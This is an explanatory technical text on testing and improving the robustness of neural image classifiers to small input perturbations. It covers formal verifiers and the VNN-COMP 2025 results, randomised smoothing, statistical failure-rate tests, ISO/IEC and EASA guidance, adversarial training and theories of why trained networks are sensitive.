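A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because an attack tests only a tiny fraction of the perturbation set. For example, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction. Counting only whole levels, the set can contain 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 3,780 digits, and PGD with 100 steps tests about 100 of them.

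*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which sampling missed many counterexamples. Each tool in the competition received networks and properties, such as "every input in this range gets the same label", and had to prove each property or find a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples points spread evenly over the range, refines the most extreme ones, and reports the property as true if it finds no violation, without proving it. Of 1,080 properties of two small text classifiers, SobolBox reported 795 as true. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's 795 verdicts were wrong.

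A verifier is a program that analyzes all inputs in a set at once to check whether a property holds. It returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A sound verifier never returns a proof of a false property, and a complete one always returns a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Lipschitz constants also give provably safe distances, but most verifiers follow the network's calculation more closely, unit by unit.

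### Exact solvers

An exact solver covers both cases of a ReLU, y = x and y = 0, with one set of constraints and a switch z, which is either 0 or 1. If the input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u × z, y ≤ x − l × (1 − z)

When z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x. When z = 0, the first and third force y to equal 0.

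The solver writes such constraints for every unit, then adds the limits on the input and the condition that a rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. Any solution is an input at which the model fails or the two classes tie. If no solution exists, the model is stable on the whole set. This method is called mixed-integer programming, and α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks.

Checking is again difficult because n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, about a million billion for n = 50. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, reduces the work with a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that some settings contradict each other, it records the conflict and skips every combination that contains it. For example, if unit 3 cannot be on while unit 7 is off, it can skip a quarter of all combinations.

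### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is much faster. It carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one operation at a time. The result is always a valid range for the output, but it can be too wide. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, for x between 0.4 and 0.6

Both ReLUs receive the same x and return the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6, so their outputs cancel and y is always exactly 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated, so it allows their difference to range from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and y to range from −0.1 to 0.3. Because that range includes negative values, interval arithmetic can't prove that y stays positive, even though it does.

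A verifier can avoid this error by tracking the shared input. It writes x as 0.5 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Since x is always positive, both ReLUs return 0.5 + 0.1e, e disappears in the subtraction, and 0.1 remains. Sets described this way are called zonotopes, and the tools CORA and PyRAT use them.

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds when each input reaches the output by only one path. In the linear model with 10,000 inputs, a change of at most 0.004 per pixel moves the score by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which is the true range. In a deep network, every pixel influences the output through many paths, so the computed interval is wider than the true range, and the excess grows from layer to layer.

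### Linear relaxation

Tracking shared inputs becomes harder when a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, because the output is then no longer a linear function of the input. Linear relaxation encloses the unit between two straight lines. If x lies between −1 and 1, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

for any slope α between 0 and 1. A verifier passes these lines through the network in place of the units and obtains a linear limit on the output.

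The choice of slope matters. Suppose the property is that

y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

stays positive for x between −1 and 1. The property is true, since y is 0.1 for negative x and x + 0.1 for positive x. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −0.9. Relaxation replaces ReLU(2x) with its lower line, 2αx, and ReLU(x) with its upper line, (x + 1)/2, which gives

y ≥ (2α − 0.5)x − 0.4

With α = 0, the lowest possible value is −0.9, no better than with intervals. With α = 1, it is −1.9. The best slope is 0.25, which cancels the x term and gives −0.4. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which PGD also uses to raise the loss. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor search can leave the result inconclusive but cannot make it wrong.

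### Branch and bound

Even the best slope gives a lower limit of −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.1. The verifier can then split the problem into cases. If the first ReLU is on, x lies between 0 and 1, both units output their inputs unchanged, and y = x + 0.1. If the first ReLU is off, both units return 0 and y = 0.1. Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete.

Branch and bound calculates a limit and, if the limit is inconclusive, splits the problem and calculates a limit for each part. It sets aside any part that satisfies the property and stops if it finds a counterexample. If good limits settle large groups of the 2ⁿ combinations early, the method does not have to check most of them individually.

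A verifier can also split the range of an input. For the function with two identical ReLUs, halving the range of x gives intervals for y that reach down to 0, which does not prove that y is positive. Halving each part again gives four pieces with a width of 0.05, and plain interval arithmetic then proves that y lies between 0.05 and 0.15 in each. Splitting inputs works well when there are few, but halving the range of every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

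Progress is easiest to see on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. The original checks of the networks' properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

### What the tools solved in 2025

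Seven tools took part in the final evaluation of VNN-COMP 2025. The organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost, awarded 10 points for a correct answer and none for an inconclusive one, and deducted 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems (95%), and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The other tools solved between 39% and 90%, excluding answers that the organisers judged wrong when they allowed for small rounding differences.

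The overall share depends heavily on the text classifiers, which supplied two fifths of the problems. Results for individual groups of networks, including some from a second track, vary more:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
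| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifiers | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters alone does not determine how hard a problem is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Transformers multiply intermediate results together, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

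The share of solved problems also differs from the share of pictures on which a network is robust, because a counterexample counts as a solution. In addition, the transformer problems exclude pictures for which PGD found an adversarial example or a simple verifier found a proof. The remaining problems were hard by design, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

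Some of the reported proofs were wrong. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. At least 19 problems must be in both groups, so NNV was wrong on those. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. On another set of 50 problems, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, so the 12 proofs reported by NeuralSAT and the 18 reported by CORA were also wrong.

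The organisers also found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because computers round intermediate results differently. They therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 networks under the exact rule and last under the tolerant one. Kaulen and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. The next contest is scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon, according to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* page.

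### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for these verifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method builds a new classifier from an existing one. To label a picture, the new classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original classifier on the noisy picture, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent label.

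Let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent label under this noise, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the formula of Ford and colleagues. If there are only two classes, or if one assumes the worst case in which the runner-up receives all the remaining probability, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

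In the linear model with 10,000 inputs, adding noise with σ = 0.25 to every pixel gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25. Without noise, the score is 0.5, two standard deviations above the boundary, so the noisy input is labelled A with probability 0.977. The certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the true distance to the boundary.

The formula is exact here because the boundary is flat. A flat boundary is also the worst case, because no other classifier that labels 97.7% of the noisy copies A loses that majority sooner as the picture moves towards the boundary. The certificate therefore holds for a boundary of any shape, unlike Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to an ordinary model's nearest error.

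The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. Suppose the original classifier labels a picture correctly but makes a mistake in a tiny region 0.01 away. Random noise almost never lands in that region, so the vote is unchanged and the certificate is valid. An attacker can still fool the original classifier with a change of 0.01. The guarantee therefore covers a deployed system only if it also uses the vote, which means running the network many times for each picture.

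The certificate also holds only with a chosen confidence, because p₁ has to be estimated from a sample. The tester counts how often the label appears in the sample and calculates a lower limit for p₁. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and a confidence of 99.9%. If the linear model gives the label A to 97.7% of 100,000 noisy copies of its picture, the lower limit is about 0.976, and the certified radius falls from 0.5 to about 0.49.

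Sampling also limits the radius that a test can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p₁ is 0.99993, which corresponds to a radius of 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is about 2.5σ. A much larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by placing a ready-made denoiser from an image generator in front of an ordinary classifier.

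That radius is small for pictures with 150,528 values. A change with a Euclidean norm of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.0013, a third of one brightness level. The usual ImageNet limit in the maximum norm lets every value change by 4/255, which is 12 times as much. A certificate for the Euclidean ball covers small changes to every pixel and larger changes to a few pixels, but not the attacks behind the leaderboard's 62% for ImageNet, so the two percentages cannot be compared directly.

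### Tests on random samples

A tester can also estimate how often the model fails without checking every perturbation. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent trials would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0003. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0003. In general, when no trial fails, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Three failures in 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.0008.

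This limit applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel to the linear model's picture will almost certainly produce no failures in 10,000 trials, and the limit of 0.0003 is correct for that noise. It does not apply to changes computed by an attacker or to fog, because the trials contained only noise.

The trials must also be independent. Ten thousand video frames from 20 flights are not 10,000 independent trials, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If each flight counts as one trial, the 95% limit on the share of flights with a failure is 14%. The calculation is also invalid if developers correct the model after each failure and retest it on the same data, because they have fitted the model to the test data.

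Showing that a failure rate is small requires many trials. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Engineers who study rare events, such as the collapse of a structure, have methods that need far fewer trials. Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar applied one of them, multilevel splitting, to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). The method reaches the rare failure through a series of less rare events:

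1. Draw random inputs from the chosen distribution and calculate the margin for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest margins, and note the margin that separates them from the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and move each copy at random, in a way that respects the original distribution, but reject any move that takes the margin back above the noted value.
4. Repeat until a substantial share of the inputs fail, then multiply the shares from all rounds.

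In the linear model with noise of 0.1 per pixel, a failure requires a five-standard-deviation drop in the score, which has a probability of about 0.00000029. Ordinary sampling would produce about one failure per 3.5 million trials. Splitting first keeps the tenth of the inputs with scores below about 0.37, then the lowest tenth of the next group, with scores below 0.27, and continues with cutoffs of 0.19, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.02. After six rounds, about 29% of the inputs have scores below zero. The estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.29 = 0.00000029, and the method needs only thousands of inputs per round.

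Webb and colleagues note that when a property is false, a verifier returns a counterexample, while their method also estimates the share of inputs that fail. The method works on larger networks than verification does. Any violation it finds is certain, but a finding of no violations is only an estimate. That estimate can be wrong when the failures lie in a small isolated region whose surroundings have large margins, because nothing then steers the samples that survive each round towards that region.

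### Procedures in ISO/IEC 24029

Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, published in 2023, covers formal methods such as verifiers. Its 2022 draft divides an assessment into three steps: describing the network as a mathematical model, stating the requirement mathematically, and using a formal method to check whether the model meets it. The draft lists four kinds of property, including stability, and gives each a criterion for deciding whether the network passes.

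One example in the draft is checking whether a network that labels a picture "car" could give a different answer if any one pixel were changed in any way. For the linear model with 10,000 inputs, it is easy to prove that no such change can alter the answer, since one pixel can move the score of 0.5 by at most 0.01. The domain of the result is as important as the verdict, because the same proof does not cover changes to many pixels at once.

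Part 3, which covers statistical methods, was still an ISO/IEC draft for comment in December 2025. It requires organisations to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. An organisation that sets none at the outset must do so during development, based on the system's ordinary performance. This prevents the organisation from choosing a threshold after seeing which value the model can meet.

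For tests that estimate failure probabilities, the draft calls the threshold a critical probability, and the system counts as robust if the probability of a violation is lower. The tester should compare this threshold with the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability, not with the observed failure rate. Suppose the critical probability is 0.001. A test with no failures in 10,000 trials passes because the limit is 0.0003. A test with no failures in 2,000 trials has the same observed rate of zero, but its limit is 0.0015, so it has not shown that the model meets the requirement.

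The draft also requires testing each perturbation separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. A camera may work in rain and in darkness but fail on a rainy night. After deployment, the organisation should test again if the hardware uses a different numerical precision or performs the calculations in a different order. Results can differ between machines, as they did in VNN-COMP 2025, where some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another.

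The draft's suggestion to treat low entropy in a model's predictions as a sign of robustness is weaker. Entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one class. The model that always answers "cat" would have an entropy of zero if it were completely certain each time, so low entropy can only support other evidence.

### EASA's guidance for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and aviation equipment. Its Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024) sets objectives for machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist. In November 2025, the agency took a step towards such rules with a public consultation (NPA 2025-07) on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

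The concept paper's central idea is learning assurance, which is based on evidence about the data, the training process, the trained model and the version of the model that runs on the aircraft. In conventional assurance for aviation software, developers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but they cannot do this for weights set by training.

Two of EASA's stability objectives cover the learning algorithm and the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data produce only small changes in the resulting model. The stability of a trained model concerns changes to its input, much as in the ISO/IEC drafts. EASA uses "robustness" more broadly. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for the agency, it includes unusual combinations of conditions, outliers, inputs from outside the expected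 distribution and adversarial inputs.

The consortium also studied applications with numerical targets, such as a speech recogniser for air traffic control that should get no more than 10% of words wrong regardless of background noise, accent and speed of speech. No verifier could prove such a property for all possible recordings, so a statistical test is the natural choice. Proof is practical for a network with five numerical inputs, such as one in ACAS Xu. The report's experiments on data quality led to a similar conclusion, that no single method or tool is enough.

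### The ForMuLA study of bearing life

Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the ForMuLA study, by EASA and the aerospace company Collins, as an example of using formal methods to produce evidence for certification. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page summarises the study, which appeared in April 2023. The study examines a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace the bearing.

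The network's output is a number, so "the same label" cannot serve as the criterion. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a talk on certifying networks of this kind, gives a suitable one. For an input X, the engineer sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the output. For a changed input Z, the violation is

g = the larger of f(Z) − u and l − f(Z)

where f(Z) is the network's output. The network is stable at X if g is never positive for any Z in the perturbation set, for example all inputs within 5% of X. Suppose the limits are 90 and 110 hours. An output of 108 hours gives g = −2, which is acceptable, and an output of 113 hours gives g = 3, which is a violation.

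Collins released networks and properties for the same task as a public benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues describe them in detail. The three convolutional networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. Each receives 400 to 800 numbers, which are measurements from several sensors at successive times. There are three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
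- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. For example, a sign of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
- If-then: the estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

The second and third kinds cover more than stability. For example, an if-then property for a badly worn bearing can expose a network that always predicts 100 hours.

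The ForMuLA report deliberately recommends no particular tool, but VNN-COMP 2025 tested seven on the public benchmark. Six solved all 62 problems, each finding 39 properties true and 23 false, while the seventh, SobolBox, solved 34. The 23 counterexamples are as useful to an engineer as the proofs, because each is a specific set of sensor readings for which the network breaks a requirement. The developers can retrain the network, narrow its operating domain or add a check to the surrounding software.

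EASA concluded from the study that formal methods can provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. The benchmark's robustness properties support that caution, since they allow at most 16 of at least 400 inputs to change. They cover a few faulty readings well, but not a disturbance that affects every sensor at once, such as a change in temperature. An assessor would need statistical tests, or proofs over a larger perturbation set, to cover that case.

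## Training models to be less sensitive, and what it costs

When an attack or a verifier finds an input that a network gets wrong, developers can add that input to the training data. Adversarial training builds this into every training step, attacking the current network and adjusting its weights so that it does better on the altered inputs. Most progress towards robust image classifiers has come from this method, but the resulting networks are usually less accurate on unaltered pictures.

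### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights: average over training examples of [maximum over δ in the perturbation set of loss(x + δ, y)]

The inner maximum is an attack that finds the worst altered version of one picture, and the outer minimum is training on that version instead of the original. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

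A training step on the linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01 might use two pictures. The first, labelled A, has pixels of 0.51 where the weight is positive and 0.50 where it is negative, so its score is 0.5. The second, labelled B, has these values swapped, so its score is −0.5. Each pixel may change by up to 0.006.

1. Attack both pictures. Shifting every pixel by 0.006 in the harmful direction moves the scores to −0.1 and 0.1, so the model now gets both wrong.
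2. Compute the loss on the altered pictures. With the usual logistic loss, it rises from 0.47 to 0.74 per picture.
3. Keep the altered pixels fixed and compute the gradient of this loss with respect to each weight.
4. Move each weight a small distance against its gradient.

A pixel with a positive weight has a value of 0.51 in the A picture and 0.50 in the B picture, so a step of ordinary training raises the weight. The attack shifts each value by 0.006, to 0.504 and 0.506, so the step lowers the weight instead. Negative weights rise for the same reason, and all 10,000 weights move towards zero. The two pictures differ by only 0.01 at each pixel and the attacker can change both, so these pixels are useful for training only if the limit on each change is below 0.005. A pixel that was white in A and black in B would still have values of 0.994 and 0.006 after the attack, so its weight would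 grow.

For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. Step 3 treats the altered picture as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. John Danskin's theorem justifies this if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for networks with ReLUs, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. The researchers also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses were very similar, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations.

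With ordinary training, their CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With adversarial training that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, it classified 87.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and its accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Training against attacks failed when the attack was too weak or the network too small. Networks trained against the one-step attack FGSM at this limit learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks could learn the task from ordinary pictures but gave the same answer to every picture when trained against PGD. A robust decision boundary has to pass around a whole cube of altered versions of each picture instead of a single point, which may require a more complicated shape than a small network can produce.

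The method also takes much more compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the compute needed for each training step by nine.

### Jacobian penalties, TRADES and Lipschitz networks

A Jacobian penalty avoids the attack. The training program minimises

loss(x, y) + λ × ‖J(x)‖²

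where J(x) is the Jacobian, the norm is usually the Frobenius norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the network flatter at the training pictures but does not control what happens further away. The linear model with rounded pixels, for example, has a penalty of zero almost everywhere but is still easy to fool. The penalty can help all the same, as it did in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests.

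TRADES, the method that *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, keeps the attack but separates two kinds of error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the model misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that the model classifies correctly but an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the two are about 12.7% and 41.5%, for a total of 54.2%.

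The TRADES loss has a term for each:

loss(x, y) + β × greatest difference between the predicted probabilities for x and for x + δ

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains that the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and that a few PGD steps find the δ that makes it large. The second term does not use the true label, so a model that always answers "cat" with the same confidence would reduce it to zero. The first term prevents this. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on accuracy for unaltered pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used a β of 5.

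Developers can also limit a network's Lipschitz constant by design, for example by rescaling each layer to a spectral norm of at most 1. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, so the margin for each picture gives a distance within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. Calculating this distance doesn't require running an attack or random sampling.

A network with a limited Lipschitz constant may be harder to fit to its training data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that two training pictures from different classes that lie very close together force a large Lipschitz constant on any network that fits both. If the pictures are 0.1 apart and the target score differences are 1 for one and −1 for the other, the Lipschitz constant of the score difference must be at least 20. If the constant is limited to 1, the best achievable score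 differences are 0.05 and −0.05. Even with these small margins, any change to either picture smaller than 0.05 leaves its classification the same. This distance is half the gap between the pictures, and no classifier could guarantee more for both.

The drawback comes from enforcing the limit through the product of layer norms. This product is often far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, so a network that keeps the product at 1 may be much less sensitive than it needs to be.

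### Why ordinary training produces sensitive models

Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, however small. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequence in an artificial task with two classes, −1 and +1. One strong feature equals the true class 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals η times the class plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

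Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature points to the right class 51.2% of the time. But the average of the 10,000 features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who can change each one by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03, and a classifier that uses only the average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are −1 and +1.

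Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding weakly related pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

### Experiments on fragile features

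In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs contain patterns like the weak features. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the true label, and robust if it stays correlated under the worst perturbation an attacker is allowed to make. A useful feature that loses this correlation under attack is non-robust, or fragile.

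In their first experiment, the researchers tried to remove fragile features from CIFAR-10. They ran each training picture through an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in the last layer before the class scores. They then took a different, randomly chosen picture, adjusted its pixels until it produced similar values, and gave the result the original picture's label. They trained a new network on these rebuilt pictures without adversarial training and tested it on the normal test set. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source.

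| Training pictures | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under attack, Euclidean limit 0.25 | Under attack, Euclidean limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

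Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The sensitivity of ordinary networks therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

In the second experiment, the useful information was almost entirely in fragile features. The researchers altered each training picture, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then recorded that label as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these altered pictures and their new labels, then tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

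When the wrong labels were random, the new network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the researchers gave every class the label of the next class on the list. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, although a network that learned from the visible objects would give each test picture the next class's label and be wrong nearly every time. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, the two versions gave 87.9% and 64.4%. The tiny perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

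This also helps explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another, because both networks may have learned the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the stricter collection. The source network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from that collection.

Gabriel Goh is one of several researchers who have published objections. He showed that robust features leak some information into the version with random labels, enough to give a classifier a small amount of accuracy. This leak cannot explain the results of the stricter version, where robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that the formal definition would count a mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one as a fragile useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this gap in the definition but reply that networks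 could not have learned to classify real pictures from such mixtures.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify real pictures. Some adversarial examples are therefore simply errors. Ilyas and colleagues agree that fragile features need not be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes a cause inside the network called superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another.

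People may have some sense of fragile features too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Robust networks may also have to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions very closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

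√(nd/p)

The proof is a counting argument. When inputs have many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has almost the same value at nearly all random inputs. The chance that one such function, chosen in advance, fits n noisy labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

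CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. By this formula, a network needs roughly 150 million parameters to have a Lipschitz constant of order 1. A network with 1.5 million parameters must have a constant of order 10 or more. Fitting the 50,000 labels without limiting the constant takes only about 50,000 parameters.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

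- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions, or are a mixture of groups that do.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than a perfect rule without knowledge of the noise could.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves related results without the second assumption.

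The figure of 150 million is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the theorem's constants are very loose. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), for example, includes a factor of 1/512 in its version of the lower bound. Even in the most favourable case, that bound implies a Lipschitz constant of 1 or more on CIFAR-10 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, it also requires nearly random labels, which CIFAR-10 does not have.

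The dimension d is also uncertain, because neighbouring pixels are similar and images therefore vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet. If the same number applied to CIFAR-10, nd would be only 2 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law's predictions with real networks, but call the comparison highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed, depending on the effective dimension of the data. For ImageNet, it predicts 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

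A large number of parameters does not guarantee robustness on new pictures. A function with a small bump at each training picture would be smooth and would fit all the labels with n(d + 1) parameters, but it would only have memorised the training data. Larger networks also don't always do better in practice. With the same computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 79 million parameters did about one percentage point better under AutoAttack than an earlier one with 267 million, because the smaller network trained on more pictures.

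### Is the loss of accuracy avoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the loss is unavoidable in their artificial task, however much training data is available. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier that is right 99% of the time must get at least four fifths of those cases right, so it has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the strong one. But an attacker can create the same contradiction in the other 95% of cases, and the classifier will then usually choose the wrong class, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

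*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the perturbed inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples. With 10,000 weak features, a typical attack makes them together favour the wrong class by about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the right class by only 19 to one. Anyone judging the altered input by the task's own probabilities would therefore also choose the "wrong" class. The theorem is valid for robust accuracy, which scores altered inputs against their original labels, but it doesn't show that a classifier must make mistakes on inputs whose correct label is clear.

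In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when the full datasets were used.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the training methods cause the loss of accuracy. They measured the maximum-norm distance between each picture and the nearest one of a different class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. Two pictures that far apart cannot become identical if each changes by at most 0.031. The classes in the other three datasets were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

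They then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any classes with such a gap. This classifier chooses the class that contains the possible picture nearest to the input. If the classes are at least 2r apart, changing a picture by at most r cannot bring it closer to another class than to its own.

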